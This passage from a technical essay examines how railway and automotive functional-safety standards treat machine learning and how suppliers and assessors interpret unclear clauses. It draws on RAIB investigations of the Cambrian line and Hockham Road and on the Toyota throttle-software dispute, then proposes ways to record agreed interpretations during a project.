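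The dash at Basic Integrity leaves the choice open, so the supplier needs no special rationale, though it is easy to misread as "not allowed" or "not applicable". Combined with the rules on assessment, this gives the supplier a lot of freedom. If the camera only warned the driver, who then made the decision, analysts might rate it Basic Integrity. The supplier could then use the same network without an outside software assessor, even though a driver who has learned to trust the warning may stop looking.

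### The 2026 draft amendment

In a draft amendment to EN 50716, CENELEC set out to correct "misunderstandings" of these provisions, including one about whether entry 13 covers tools. If it did, a static analyser that used machine learning to sort its warnings would be "not recommended" in every project from SIL 1 upwards, even though it never runs on the train.

CENELEC proposes adding to clause 7.3.4.14 a statement that the techniques in Table A.3 are for the architecture of "run-time functions". The table would be "not directly applicable" to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. This settles the case of the static analyser, but the word "directly" unfortunately suggests that the table might apply indirectly. The mention of application data could also help a supplier who claims that weights are data. It is better to treat the camera's network as a run-time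 function, however its weights were produced, and the draft would be clearer if it included that example.

A new note would explain that tools of all three classes can contain machine learning. A coding assistant would then be T1, T2 or T3 depending on the effect of its output, like any other tool. If it writes source code that goes to the compiler, an assessor could reasonably choose T3 and ask for evidence that the code is correct, which human review of every line might provide.

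For cloud tools whose models change over time, the draft also recommends that suppliers record the model versions and consider keeping local copies, so that they can reproduce a result years later. A supplier may not control when the provider replaces a model, and the draft accepts that the two may need to coordinate. These are only "should" statements, but a supplier must already justify new versions of T2 and T3 tools, which would be a lot of work if the model changed every week.

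The entry for machine learning at Basic Integrity remains a dash. The plan for the amendment was to acknowledge the potential of machine learning in "non-safety-critical areas" and add examples to complement the dash. A reader who equates such areas with Basic Integrity could repeat the old mistake made with "SIL 0".

CENELEC gives two reasons for limiting the amendment to broadly editorial changes. Standards for verifying and validating machine learning in railways and similar fields are at an early stage, so the committee has little mature material to cite in support of less restrictive rules. It also wants to leave developers free to explore the technology where this is safe. The first reason is convincing. The second fits tools better than train functions, since keeping the NR rankings does little to encourage the use of machine learning on trains. The draft softens the tone slightly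 by dropping a sentence from the 2023 text that limited current use of machine learning components to industries without requirements for rigorous software verification.

CENELEC sent the draft to its national members in April 2026, with a deadline of 26 June. Publication is planned for 25 April 2027, and until then the 2023 wording applies. A supplier might still show the draft to an assessor as evidence of what the committee meant, but according to its cover, the text may change and nobody may refer to it as a European Standard.

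### What the newer documents add

Car makers have more guidance. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that can arise even when a system has no fault. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, which can be gaps in the specification or limits on performance, and its scope includes the insufficiencies of artificial intelligence algorithms. ISO 26262 covers faults. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be interpreted as a systematic fault, but holds that the two need different countermeasures.

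An insufficiency causes trouble only when a condition triggers it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The supplier looks for such conditions, improves the design, evaluates the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios, and then compares that risk with an acceptance criterion.

ISO's examples of these criteria use letters in place of numbers. One is an accident rate of one per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A matching test target might be no hazardous behaviour during a Y-hour endurance run. An assessor can check that the supplier has set X and Y and that the evidence meets them, but must judge independently whether they are strict enough. The document's scope describes it as "a general argument framework and guidance", which seems accurate.

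*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. This is Level 3 on a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5; at Levels 1 and 2 the driver must keep watching. Werling and colleagues found the ISO standards insufficient from Level 3 upwards.

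Werling and colleagues object to ISO 26262 mainly because it expects developers to resolve every error they find. Suppose a car must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate that person to within one metre. Intensive testing will always turn up cases where the car fails, and developers can make these cases rarer but can't eliminate them. Under ISO 21448, the supplier is supposed to break down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this.

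ISO (2024) published the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. The document has a clause on requirements for conformity, so a supplier can claim to conform and an assessor can check the claim against those requirements. Its scope includes the derivation of safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, verification and validation, and the evidence for an argument that the whole system is safe. But according to Werling and colleagues, ISO assumes in the document that someone has already assigned measurable targets, such as error rates, to the AI component. A supplier could therefore follow the document carefully and still use a target that is far too lenient.

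ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes a technical report for all industries. The report distinguishes AI inside a safety function (such as the door camera), conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions (such as a coding assistant). Because it is a technical report, it contains information but no requirements, so a supplier can't conform to it in the usual sense.

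ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, explains in the proposal that the work is needed because existing cross-industry standards don't comprehensively address safety-critical AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes part 1 as requirements for use with the applicable functional-safety standards. Part 2 provides guidance, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 contains examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* records.

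| Document | Status | What it gives an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | standard, June 2022 | a process, with acceptance criteria that the supplier must quantify |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | specification, December 2024 | requirements for conformity, but performance targets come from elsewhere |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | technical report, January 2024 | guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | in preparation, with part 3 at committee draft in April 2026 | requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2, examples in part 3 |

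### Keeping machine learning out of higher levels

The simplest policy is to exclude trained components from functions above a certain integrity level. An assessor can then reach a verdict without judging a network. Typical error rates also support this policy. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* puts them at between one in ten and one in a thousand for common classification tasks, whereas a SIL 4 function may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The error rates date from 2022 and depend on the task, but a network with such a rate could not perform a SIL 4 function alone.

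The argument is weaker at SIL 1 and 2, since one failure in a thousand demands is at the strict end of the SIL 2 band, but EN 50716 gives machine learning the same NR ranking at SIL 1 as at SIL 4. Excluding machine learning can also reduce safety. The same work warns that useful autonomous machines might never reach the European market, even if they would reduce accidents. If the door camera is rejected, the train may depend on a driver glancing at a monitor, and nobody has to measure how often the driver misses a strap.

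A committee could instead write a technique table for machine learning, with stricter techniques at higher SILs. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* explains that this is difficult because the new techniques should be as effective as the existing ones for ordinary code at the same SIL. The standards give no measure of how effective the existing techniques are, so the committee has nothing to compare the new ones with.

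### Surrounding it with conventional safeguards

A supplier can also keep the trained component and limit the harm it can do. For a lane-keeping system, Werling and colleagues describe a limiter that caps the steering force. The limiter needs no camera or complex perception, so the supplier can develop it to ASIL D by ordinary methods. If the car drifts gently out of its lane, the driver can usually correct it, and this remaining hazard normally gets a QM rating. The supplier might accept one such failure in 1,000 hours and check the rate in road tests.

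This arrangement appeals to assessors because the most demanding requirements fall on software that the existing clauses fit. But it depends on an attentive driver. At Level 3 the driver may be looking elsewhere, so a gentle drift can also end in a crash, and the perception software itself has to meet a high safety requirement.

Simple safeguards can also make a machine less useful. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* gives the example of a robot arm that works beside people. A permanent speed limit reduces the risk but slows the work. The robot could instead slow down only when someone is near, but it would then have to detect people reliably, which may require machine learning again.

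The door camera presents the same difficulty. A pressure sensor in the door edge can stop the train from leaving with an arm in the door, whatever the network outputs. But if the supplier added the camera to detect straps too thin for the sensor, the sensor gives no protection when the camera misses one. The assessor has to determine which hazards the safeguard covers without the network, and treat the network as safety-related for the rest.

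### Judging it through a safety case

For those remaining hazards, the supplier can argue directly that the network is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* favours this approach, under the broader name "assurance case", because when an auditor checks the documents that a standard requires, the argument for why they show safety remains implicit. That matters less for the simple functions that the standards were written for. A network that interprets a busy platform may break the standards' assumptions without anyone noticing.

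A safety case makes such assumptions explicit. If an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, the case must state the assumption that their clothes let enough heat through. The assessor can then ask about thick winter jackets, and the operator may have to restrict what workers wear. For the door camera, one assumption would be that a strap is visible against the coat behind it.

The difficulty is deciding when the argument is strong enough. Werling and colleagues make part of that decision numerical, using methods they consider largely independent of whether a component uses machine learning. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Adjusted for the limited data, their estimated miss rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the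 sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Without knowledge of the design, the supplier would need about 100,000 successful stops, rather than 1,000 encounters, to support the same figure.

An assessor can check this arithmetic in minutes, but the reduction comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. The example uses a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, which work on different principles. If fog blinds the camera and the scanner together in one encounter in 10,000, the chance of a miss rises about tenfold. Two assessors with the same data could disagree about how often fog does this.

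## Documented cases in railway and automotive projects

Assessors see many disputes over conformance, but confidentiality agreements often keep them from describing any. The public cases come mainly from brief remarks by assessors, British railway accident investigations and a lawsuit over a Toyota car. Unclear wording contributed to several of them but was seldom the main cause.

### Six problems that assessors reported

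In 2014, Fusani and co-author Giuseppe Lami listed six problems they had met while working at the CNR institute in Pisa, which assesses companies in several countries and helps write standards.

| Problem | Reported consequence | Harm or risk |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50128 lacks guidance on management | failure of an important European train project, with a large financial loss | harm |
| conflicting views on using IEC 61508-3 | a big European project for infrastructure-control software got stuck | harm |
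| possible inconsistency between parts of the new EN 50126 | delay to the standard and problems in demonstrating conformance | harm |
| different interpretations of SIL 0 | suppliers developed safety-related software as quality-related | a real error, but no reported accident |
| a vendor's uncontrolled change to a draft standard | parts of the change may never be discussed or justified | risk |
| ambiguities and gaps in ISO 26262-6 | findings on conformance may vary widely | risk |

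The failed train project is the most serious case and the only one in which, by Fusani and Lami's account, a product declared conformant turned out to be unfit for safe use. They give the missing guidance as only one of the reasons for the failure, and a supplier can manage a project well without a clause requiring it. They mention the financial loss but no injuries.

The entry on IEC 61508-3 is hard to interpret because the parties may have disagreed about what a clause meant or about whether to use the standard at all. Only a disagreement about meaning would be a problem with the standard's wording.

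Checking whether a system fulfils its "specified requirements" is verification in EN 50126 but validation in EN 50128, according to a 2014 article in IRSE News, a magazine for railway signal engineers. A supplier that gives this check to its verifier could therefore satisfy one standard and not the other. The article also reports advice from a Mr Montigel that designers use common sense and look for a simpler, cheaper and perhaps safer system than the CENELEC standards seem to specify. An assessor who reads the standards strictly might not accept such a system.

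The same article quotes Kurt Preisinger, who worked for a body in Vienna that assesses railway systems under EU rules. He associated SIL 0 with one dangerous situation every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. A supplier who thought SIL 0 meant "not safety-related" would not have expected it to have a failure rate.

For ISO 26262-6, Fusani and Lami report a risk that assessors will reach different conclusions, but no case in which two assessors did. The change to a draft standard is also only a risk, but they explain how it could happen. Most members of the working groups are vendors, service providers and system integrators, and none represent end users.

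Fusani and Lami could not give more detail because of non-disclosure agreements and respect for colleagues. They don't name any project, supplier or date, or identify the disputed clauses, so outsiders can't check whether the wording was at fault or one side had misread it.

They are less guarded about assessment in general, observing that managers tend to value conformance because it helps sell the product, and rarely use it to keep a project under control. Engineers find the documents a burden and often write them late, to show to inspectors. An assessor who relies on inspecting documents may therefore be reading descriptions written after the work was finished. These observations come from years of experience rather than a survey, so they don't show how common such habits are.

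In a US tram project, different teams understood the word "parameters" differently. It could mean the values that one routine passes to another, or the settings for a particular line, such as the speed at which the doors lock. EN 50716 has a separate technique table for line-specific settings, so two teams could follow different rules for the same values.

### Missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

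A signalling failure in Wales in 2017 is much better documented. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates British railway accidents without assigning blame, had access to the supplier's design documents and published its findings in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

Since 2011, the Cambrian lines have used a pilot version of the European train-control system, which needs no lineside signals. The radio block centre, a computer at Machynlleth, sends each train permission to proceed and its maximum speed, and equipment on the train enforces the limit. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal of a separate subsystem, GEST, which sends them to the radio block centre. In October 2017 there were seven restrictions, all intended to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

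Just after 11 pm on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself. It did this 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to situations its software couldn't resolve. A restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory, and GEST was supposed to send them again. This time it didn't, but its terminal showed every restriction in place. Three trains ran over the line the next morning without their drivers reporting anything. There was no accident, but the driver of the fourth train reported a fault after passing through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h.

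### A SIL 2 subsystem and a visual check

The European specifications for the system required SIL 4, with a tolerable rate of about 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and made no exception for temporary restrictions. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), had designed GEST to SIL 2 and added a manual check to make up the difference. After a restart, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST terminal with a printed list, and could unlock the radio block centre only if the two matched.

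This required the signallers to be very reliable. A SIL 2 function may have 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. To reduce that to 10⁻⁹, the signallers would have to catch 99% of wrong uploads at the lower rate and 99.9% at the higher rate. These figures assume that whatever corrupts the upload doesn't also corrupt the display.

In GEST, a single fault could disable both the upload of restrictions and the check on it. The server program consisted of several threads, or parts that run side by side. One of them, the Operation thread, sent restrictions to the radio block centre and supplied the terminal with data on the restrictions held there. When this thread stopped, the upload failed and the terminal kept displaying the data from before the restart, so signallers could not detect the failure by comparing the screen with the list.

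Other protections failed too. The unlock button should have stayed inactive unless the restrictions were consistent, but it became active. The server had alarms for its connections to the terminal and the radio block centre, but none for the Operation thread. According to later tests, the failure would have produced an error message, but only on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

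RAIB thinks the thread probably stopped because of a corrupted entry in GEST's database. It couldn't confirm this, because staff had deleted the database contents and lost a log while trying to restore the service. Engineers built a replica of the system in France and reproduced the failure by stopping the thread. No other failure they tested matched the records.

There had been little warning during years of use. At 11 restarts a year, the system would have restarted about 70 times since 2011. Even if every restart had gone perfectly, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4% of restarts go wrong.

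### The requirement nobody wrote down

The signallers' check could work only if the information on their screen came by a different path from the one used to upload the restrictions. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements stated this explicitly.

Three of the system requirements, translated from French, concerned the display. Engineers in France used them to write software requirements for programmers in Spain. The engineers left out the requirement that the radio block centre keep sending its restrictions so that the display could be updated from them. They copied another word for word, including its mention of "special provisions" for any situation in which the two sets of data have to be resynchronised. A restart is presumably such a situation, but the requirement doesn't specify the provisions. RAIB thinks the team in Spain probably didn't know that it had to keep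 the two paths separate.

The supplier's hazard analysis came closer to the problem by including a safety requirement that the data on the terminal always be consistent with the data from the radio block centre. The supplier linked this requirement to test 27, a validation test of the terminal, but the test could not show that the requirement was met. An assessor who checked only the links between documents would have found a test for the requirement and had no reason to object.

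### What the assessor and Network Rail reviewed

EN 50129 describes three kinds of safety case: one for a reusable product, one for a type of application that combines several products, and one for a particular installation. GEST had no product safety case. The supplier covered GEST in the application safety case for the control centre, which relied on work for a French high-speed line and analysed only the differences between the two projects.

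Ansaldo STS wrote a safety report on GEST, and Network Rail, which owns the Cambrian lines, countersigned it. The report stated that the French version met its safety requirements at SIL 2 but didn't mention that its design was unfinished. The French project later changed its radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in permanent memory, so that track maintenance staff at another site wouldn't have to check them after each restart. The change also happened to remove the danger. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the display.

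The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, hadn't seen an independent assessment of the correct French version of GEST, and recorded this as an observation in its most serious category. Ansaldo STS replied that no product safety case existed because its French client, SNCF, hadn't asked for one. It supplied SNCF's review of a document covering the whole French signalling system. The review had raised five issues relevant to GEST, all of which were closed. Lloyd's Register Rail took this as proof of an independent assessment and closed its observation, although the French system had not yet entered service.

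RAIB points out that the assessor could have asked for further justification or left the observation open. Network Rail's review panel would then have been more likely to notice that GEST had no product safety case, and might have asked for more evidence.

As the client, Network Rail had to review the requirements and the safety case, but it didn't notice that the requirements omitted separate data paths. It had little experience of this technology and had hired specialists and set up review groups. However, neither the review groups nor the independent assessor had instructions to examine GEST's requirements critically. The body responsible for checking the system against EU specifications didn't have to look at GEST in detail either, because those specifications didn't cover it.

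Such limited reviews may be normal. In the talk *Investigating Software Failures*, RAIB inspector Brown (2021) describes independent assessment as risk-based sampling that does not look deeply at the design and programming. Brown adds that safety cases can have a commercial bias towards justifying a product instead of exposing its hazards. When subsystems interact, a safety-critical function can also move unintentionally into one with a lower integrity level. This is essentially what happened with GEST, which had to restore data that the SIL 4 radio block centre had lost.

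### Unclear standards or failure to follow them?

Most of the Cambrian failure came from not following the standards. EN 50129 required designers to identify single points of failure and protect against them. EN 50126 required them to track safety requirements from the hazard analysis through to validation, and EN 50128 required tests that showed the software met those requirements. Even a plain reading of these rules shows that one thread shouldn't control both the upload and the check on it. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023), which covers the Cambrian case and several other signalling failures, similarly says that following the established processes would have prevented them.

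The standard's wording probably contributed to the missing product safety case. Hitachi told RAIB that nobody could have written one for GEST, because it was based on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB considers that GEST should have had a product safety case or an equivalent, and that the documents Ansaldo STS supplied were not an adequate substitute. If an experienced supplier and the national investigators disagree about whether such a document is possible, the standard could explain better what counts as a product.

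The client's duties could also have been clearer. RSSB, a British railway industry body, published guidance on them in March 2017, six years after the system entered full service. RAIB argues that Network Rail should have recognised the problems anyway, since the guidance is based on parts of the standards that hadn't changed. That is reasonable as an argument about what the standards required, but clients presumably wouldn't have needed the guidance if the standards had been easy to apply.

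Clearer wording on these two points would have given the assessor a stronger reason to keep its observation open. Everyone might still have missed the Operation thread, because finding it required examining how the software worked.

### What changed afterwards

RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail to write a mandatory procedure for its role as a client, to improve how it learns from software failures, and to make sure staff preserve data after a failure on the Cambrian lines. It asked Hitachi to review its safety processes and to find a technical solution that met SIL 4.

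The first of these led to a new railway industry standard, RIS-0745-CCS. Stewart (2024), writing for the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, describes it as broadly a guide to applying EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 on the railway. A guide makes sense if the difficulty was partly in interpreting those standards, although it is another document that people can interpret differently.

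In the same letter, ORR closed the recommendations on learning from failures and on the technical solution. RSSB now has an online library of case studies about complex software failures, mostly from other industries. Hitachi changed the Cambrian system to store temporary restrictions in permanent memory, as the French project had done, and Network Rail has used the new version since May 2022.

Network Rail tested the new version, but according to Stewart, the tests were not a significant part of the case for its software, because testing can't guarantee that software works. The case depends on another assessor's judgment that the software complies with the same European standards. The new design is easier to judge, however, because the restrictions no longer disappear during a restart.

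### A level-crossing warning system rated SIL 3 or SIL 1

In another British case, the parties openly disagreed about an integrity level. RAIB's *Collision between a train and tractor at Hockham Road user worked crossing* (2017) concerns a crossing in Norfolk where users open the gates themselves. In 2012, Network Rail installed Bombardier's EBI Gate 200 there, a warning system that detected trains and displayed a red or green light.

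Network Rail required SIL 3 for this type of equipment. The lights depended on two programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers), and Bombardier couldn't buy one rated SIL 3. It proposed to use a fault tree, a diagram for calculating how combinations of faults could lead to a dangerous failure, to show that the complete system reached SIL 3. Network Rail's engineers reviewed this material, tried out the system at another crossing and approved it in March 2012. They had test reports but no safety case, although Network Rail's own process called for one.

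Nearly three years later, a Network Rail engineer went through the approval files and noticed that the safety case was missing. Bombardier replied that it had written one but never supplied it. Meetings between the companies failed to settle whether the system met SIL 3, and their business relationship deteriorated.

In June 2015, Network Rail asked an independent body to examine the documents. Its assessor found no evidence that the system would fail to meet the safety requirements, but considered Bombardier's justification flawed for several reasons:

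- The safety case included no certificate of compliance with EN 50128 for the software.
- Bombardier had not supplied a software verification report, which it regarded as its intellectual property.
- The fault tree used better reliability figures than the assessor thought anyone could justify for controllers without a SIL rating.
- The analysis didn't show that the controllers would fail independently, or that a single fault couldn't produce a green light with a train approaching.

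With such controllers, the assessor believed, the system could reach SIL 1 at best.

Part of this disagreement was about what a SIL means. Bombardier argued from a calculated failure rate, while the assessor also wanted evidence that the programmers had followed the software standard. RAIB's report uses both meanings. Its glossary defines a SIL as a classification that determines the techniques for developing software, but an appendix describes it as a measure of performance, with SIL 3 meaning one unsafe failure in 1,000 to 10,000 years. Choosing one definition wouldn't have been enough to approve the system, because the assessor also rejected the reliability figures and the claim of independence.

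Later descriptions of the case still differ. Network Rail set up a review to find out how it had accepted a SIL 1 system instead of a SIL 3 one. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, describes the system as operating at SIL 3 and mentions a weakness in the documentation. The independent assessor's finding was narrower than either description and concerned what the evidence could support. That finding was enough to reject the SIL 3 claim because a supplier has to demonstrate conformance.

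Network Rail decided in October 2015 that the risk was unacceptable and began switching off the system at ten crossings, including Hockham Road. Users then had to telephone a signaller for permission to cross. On 10 April 2016, a signaller who was probably tired and had little practice at that workstation gave a tractor driver permission when a train was about 64 seconds away. The train hit the tractor at 84 mph (135 km/h) and seriously injured the tractor driver.

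RAIB concluded that the warning system would almost certainly have detected the train and probably prevented the accident. But it considered that Network Rail had taken reasonable steps, including consulting the regulator, before deciding to switch the system off. Network Rail had no guarantee that the lights were safe, and users had twice reported seeing a green light as a train passed, although investigations found no fault.

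Comparing the lights with the telephone makes the decision easier to question. Hockham Road had four reported near misses between 2002 and 2012, before the lights came into use. A person answering the telephone has no SIL, and even a SIL 1 warning system might have been safer. The assessor had compared the equipment with SIL 3, as asked, but Network Rail also needed to compare it with the arrangement that would replace it.

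### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

The best-known dispute over car software began with reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked NASA engineers to investigate the electronic throttle control. They completed their report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, in January 2011. Michael Kirsch, who led the team, told Tech Briefs that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations.

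In 2013, a jury found against Toyota in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to EEJournal's *Cars, Coding, and Carelessness* (2013), the jury blamed badly written software, and the magazine's writer agreed after reading the software experts' findings. The plaintiffs' main software expert was Michael Barr, whose team had examined the code for a 2005 Toyota Camry.

Both investigations checked the code against MISRA C, a set of rules for avoiding dangerous uses of the C programming language, but they counted different things.

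| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the electronics cause the large accelerations? | Was the software sound, and could its faults cause acceleration? |
| Rules checked | the 35 MISRA rules its tools could check | MISRA C, and the 11 MISRA rules in Toyota's own coding standard |
| Violations | 14 of the 35 rules | about 80,000 individual violations, and 5 of Toyota's 11 rules |
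| Conclusion | no evidence that they did | the software was defective and could cause unintended acceleration |

NASA's figures appear in *Toyota*, a blog post by PVS-Studio, a company that sells code-checking software. Barr's come from *Toyota's killer firmware*, an article in the engineering press. The counts of 80,000 violations and 14 broken rules could describe much the same code, because a programmer who breaks one rule in a thousand places has committed a thousand violations.

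The article also states that the 1998 edition of MISRA C had 127 rules and that Toyota had complied with six of them. The figure of six seems to come from subtracting the 5 broken rules from the 11 that Toyota had adopted. It leaves out rules that Toyota had not adopted but its programmers followed anyway. NASA's tools found no violations of 21 of the 35 rules they checked, so the true number is probably higher than six, unless the two teams used very different editions of the rules.

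Some of Barr's other findings are more worrying than the broken coding rules, which don't necessarily make a program dangerous. The code had 11,000 global variables, which any part of the program can change, so a fault in one place can affect many others. On a common measure of complexity, 67 functions scored above 50, the level at which the article calls a function untestable, and the function that calculated the throttle angle scored above 100. Barr also found that Toyota's code reviews were inadequate and that it had no bug-tracking system.

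The teams also disagreed about use of the stack, an area of memory for temporary data. If the stack outgrows its space, it can overwrite other data. In *Toyota's killer firmware*, Dunn reports that Toyota claimed the program used only 41% of the available stack space, while Barr calculated about 94%. The program also contained recursion, in which a function calls itself. MISRA C forbids this because it makes the maximum stack size hard to predict. Unlike a count of rule violations, stack use is a quantity that a third party could measure or calculate from the code.

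NASA's and Barr's conclusions don't contradict each other. NASA looked for a malfunction that explained the reported accelerations and didn't find one, which doesn't prove that the software was safe. Barr showed that the software had faults that could cause acceleration, but this doesn't establish that one of them caused a particular crash. These questions are difficult to settle because failures in software and electronics may leave no physical evidence, according to a National Academy of Sciences study cited by Van Eikema Hommes.

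Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how it and NASA had reached their findings.

The dispute over Toyota's software illustrates how two competent teams can examine the same program, choose different measures and give the public opposite impressions of its safety. That problem remains under ISO 26262. The dispute can't show how well the standard works, because Toyota wrote the software years before ISO published the first edition in 2011, and nobody had to decide whether the software conformed to an ASIL.

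### Why so few disputes become public

The detailed accounts of disagreements about conformance come from railways, where RAIB publishes its investigations. Little public evidence exists for cars. Fusani and Lami report only a risk of inconsistent findings under ISO 26262-6, and the Toyota case predates the standard. The closest substitute is the experiment by Khastgir and colleagues, but it tested how people set an ASIL, not how they judge finished software.

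Documented cases are scarce partly because of confidentiality and partly because ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard. A supplier and its customer can therefore settle a disagreement privately, and neither has much to gain from publishing it. The most ordinary disputes, which end when a supplier agrees to run a few more tests, probably never become public.

The cases that become public are therefore unusual. The Cambrian system had been in full service for more than six years before a driver noticed the missing restrictions. At Hockham Road, the two companies had argued about SIL 3 for months, but RAIB investigated the argument only because a train hit a tractor. Such cases can show how a judgement went wrong, but not how often assessors disagree. Several assessors would have to judge the same project files separately and compare their findings to measure that. The names of the supplier and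 the product could be removed from the files first.

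## Settling differences of interpretation during a project

At Hockham Road, the two companies argued about SIL 3 after the equipment was in service, when neither could easily change its position. A supplier and an assessor can avoid many such arguments by agreeing early on what the unclear clauses require and writing the agreement down. EN 50716 has no procedure for this, but the agreement can be recorded in several of the documents the standard requires.

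### Agreeing on the edition and the scope

The parties first need to agree on which version of the standard applies. For the door-control software it is EN 50716:2023, but CENELEC plans to publish an amendment in April 2027. If the project is still running then, the supplier and the assessor could be working to different versions, so they should decide now which one to use.

The manufacturer and the certification body also need to agree on what the manufacturer is buying. IEC 61508 requires an independent functional safety assessment but doesn't mention certificates. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), it is not unusual for a certification body to think it sold a simple certification while the manufacturer believes it received the formal assessment. A certificate can also cover just a few clauses of the standard if both agree. Suppose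 a level sensor contains safety software and its manufacturer asks the certification body to leave out part 3, which covers software. The association advises against issuing any certificate in that case, because nobody has established whether the sensor as a whole conforms.

### Listing the clauses open to interpretation

A project team doesn't have time to debate a whole standard, so the developers, the verifier and the assessor can each mark the clauses where they're unsure what evidence would be enough, then compare their lists. A clause belongs on the joint list if different readings of it would lead to different work.

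For IEC 61508, the assessment templates of the CASS scheme (Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems) are a useful starting point. *The CASS Guide* (The CASS Scheme Association, 2023) describes each template as a list of "targets of evaluation". Each target groups all the clauses on one subject, even if they are in different sections of the standard, which makes conflicts between them easier to notice. The template has space for the supplier's documents and the assessor's comments, but it doesn't mark which clauses are doubtful, so the parties have to do that themselves.

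A project glossary can define disputed words. Clause 5.3.2.8 of EN 50716 requires each term to have the same meaning in every project document. If that is impossible for historical reasons, the project must list the different meanings. Such a list could have helped the teams on the US tram project with the word "parameters".

### A worked interpretation record

The table on test coverage in EN 50716 is a good candidate for the list, since assessors can disagree, as described earlier, about which code is practicable to test. For the door software, the record might look like this:

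| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | EN 50716:2023, Table A.21, requirements 1 and 4, at SIL 2 |
| Open points | no minimum percentage; "practicable" has no definition |
| Readings considered | (a) measure the coverage and report whatever it is; (b) run every statement that testers can practicably reach, and analyse the rest |
| Reading chosen | (b), where "practicable" means reachable through the normal inputs or by disconnecting a sensor, without a debugger |
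| Reason | (a) would allow untested locking code; a debugger changes the program's timing, so the test would be of limited value |
| Evidence | a coverage report for each component, and a static analysis of every unreached statement, checked by a second engineer |
| Assessor's answer | accepted on 3 March, except that testers must also use a debugger on the speed comparison |
| Reopen if | the integrity level, the edition or the test equipment changes |

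Suppose the software has 2,000 statements and the tests reach 1,960. The supplier has finished under reading (a), but under reading (b) it still has to analyse the other 40 statements. At two hours each, that is 80 hours of work, which the supplier can plan for if it knows early enough.

The entry for the reason is easy to skip but matters most later. If the supplier buys test equipment that can set memory values without affecting the timing, the argument against a debugger no longer applies, and both sides can see from the entry that they need to reconsider their interpretation.

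The supplier can keep the record in its Software Quality Assurance Plan, and the assessor can cite it in the Software Assessment Plan as a pass/fail criterion.

### Getting the assessor's answer before the work is done

According to a note in EN 50716, involving the assessor early is an advantage. The assessor must agree the scope and contents of the validation plan, which makes one early exchange compulsory. The 61508 Association reads IEC 61508-3 more strictly, as requiring the assessor of a device's software to be involved very early in its development.

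Involving the assessor early can conflict with impartiality. The 61508 Association's *CASS Accredited Certification* notes that accreditation rules limit the advice certification bodies can give, and suggests that suppliers also use consultants. An assessor who proposed the reading of the coverage table would later be judging their own idea. Having the supplier propose a reading is therefore safer. The assessor can then accept it, reject it or accept it with a condition, giving a reason each time. Even so, an assessor who rejects several readings before accepting one has more or less chosen it.

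The parties should also agree on a deadline for answers and on what it means if no answer comes, because a supplier who treats an unanswered email as approval may have to repeat months of testing.

### Handling a later disagreement

If the assessor objects to something the record seemed to settle, the two sides should find out what has changed. Sometimes the only change is the assessor. A new assessor may prefer a stricter reading of "practicable", and EN 50716 does not bind them to a predecessor's answer. But they would have to explain what was wrong with the recorded reason, which is harder than objecting when no reason was recorded.

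An agreement about a clause covers only conformance, not whether the software is fit for its purpose. If a new safety fault comes to light, the supplier should fix it whatever the record contains. An assessor noticed such a fault in the earlier example of the emergency brake, where the software could mistake an initial zero for a measured speed.

If the supplier and the assessor still disagree, they can ask another assessor about the disputed clause alone. They should choose that person together and agree beforehand to accept the answer. Otherwise, the original assessor lists a non-conformity in the final report, and the supplier can attach a reply.

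In the process industry, assessors can recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, according to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019). A qualified acceptance might allow the door software to enter service on one line, with staff checking the doors, until the supplier finishes the disputed tests.

### Who may assess

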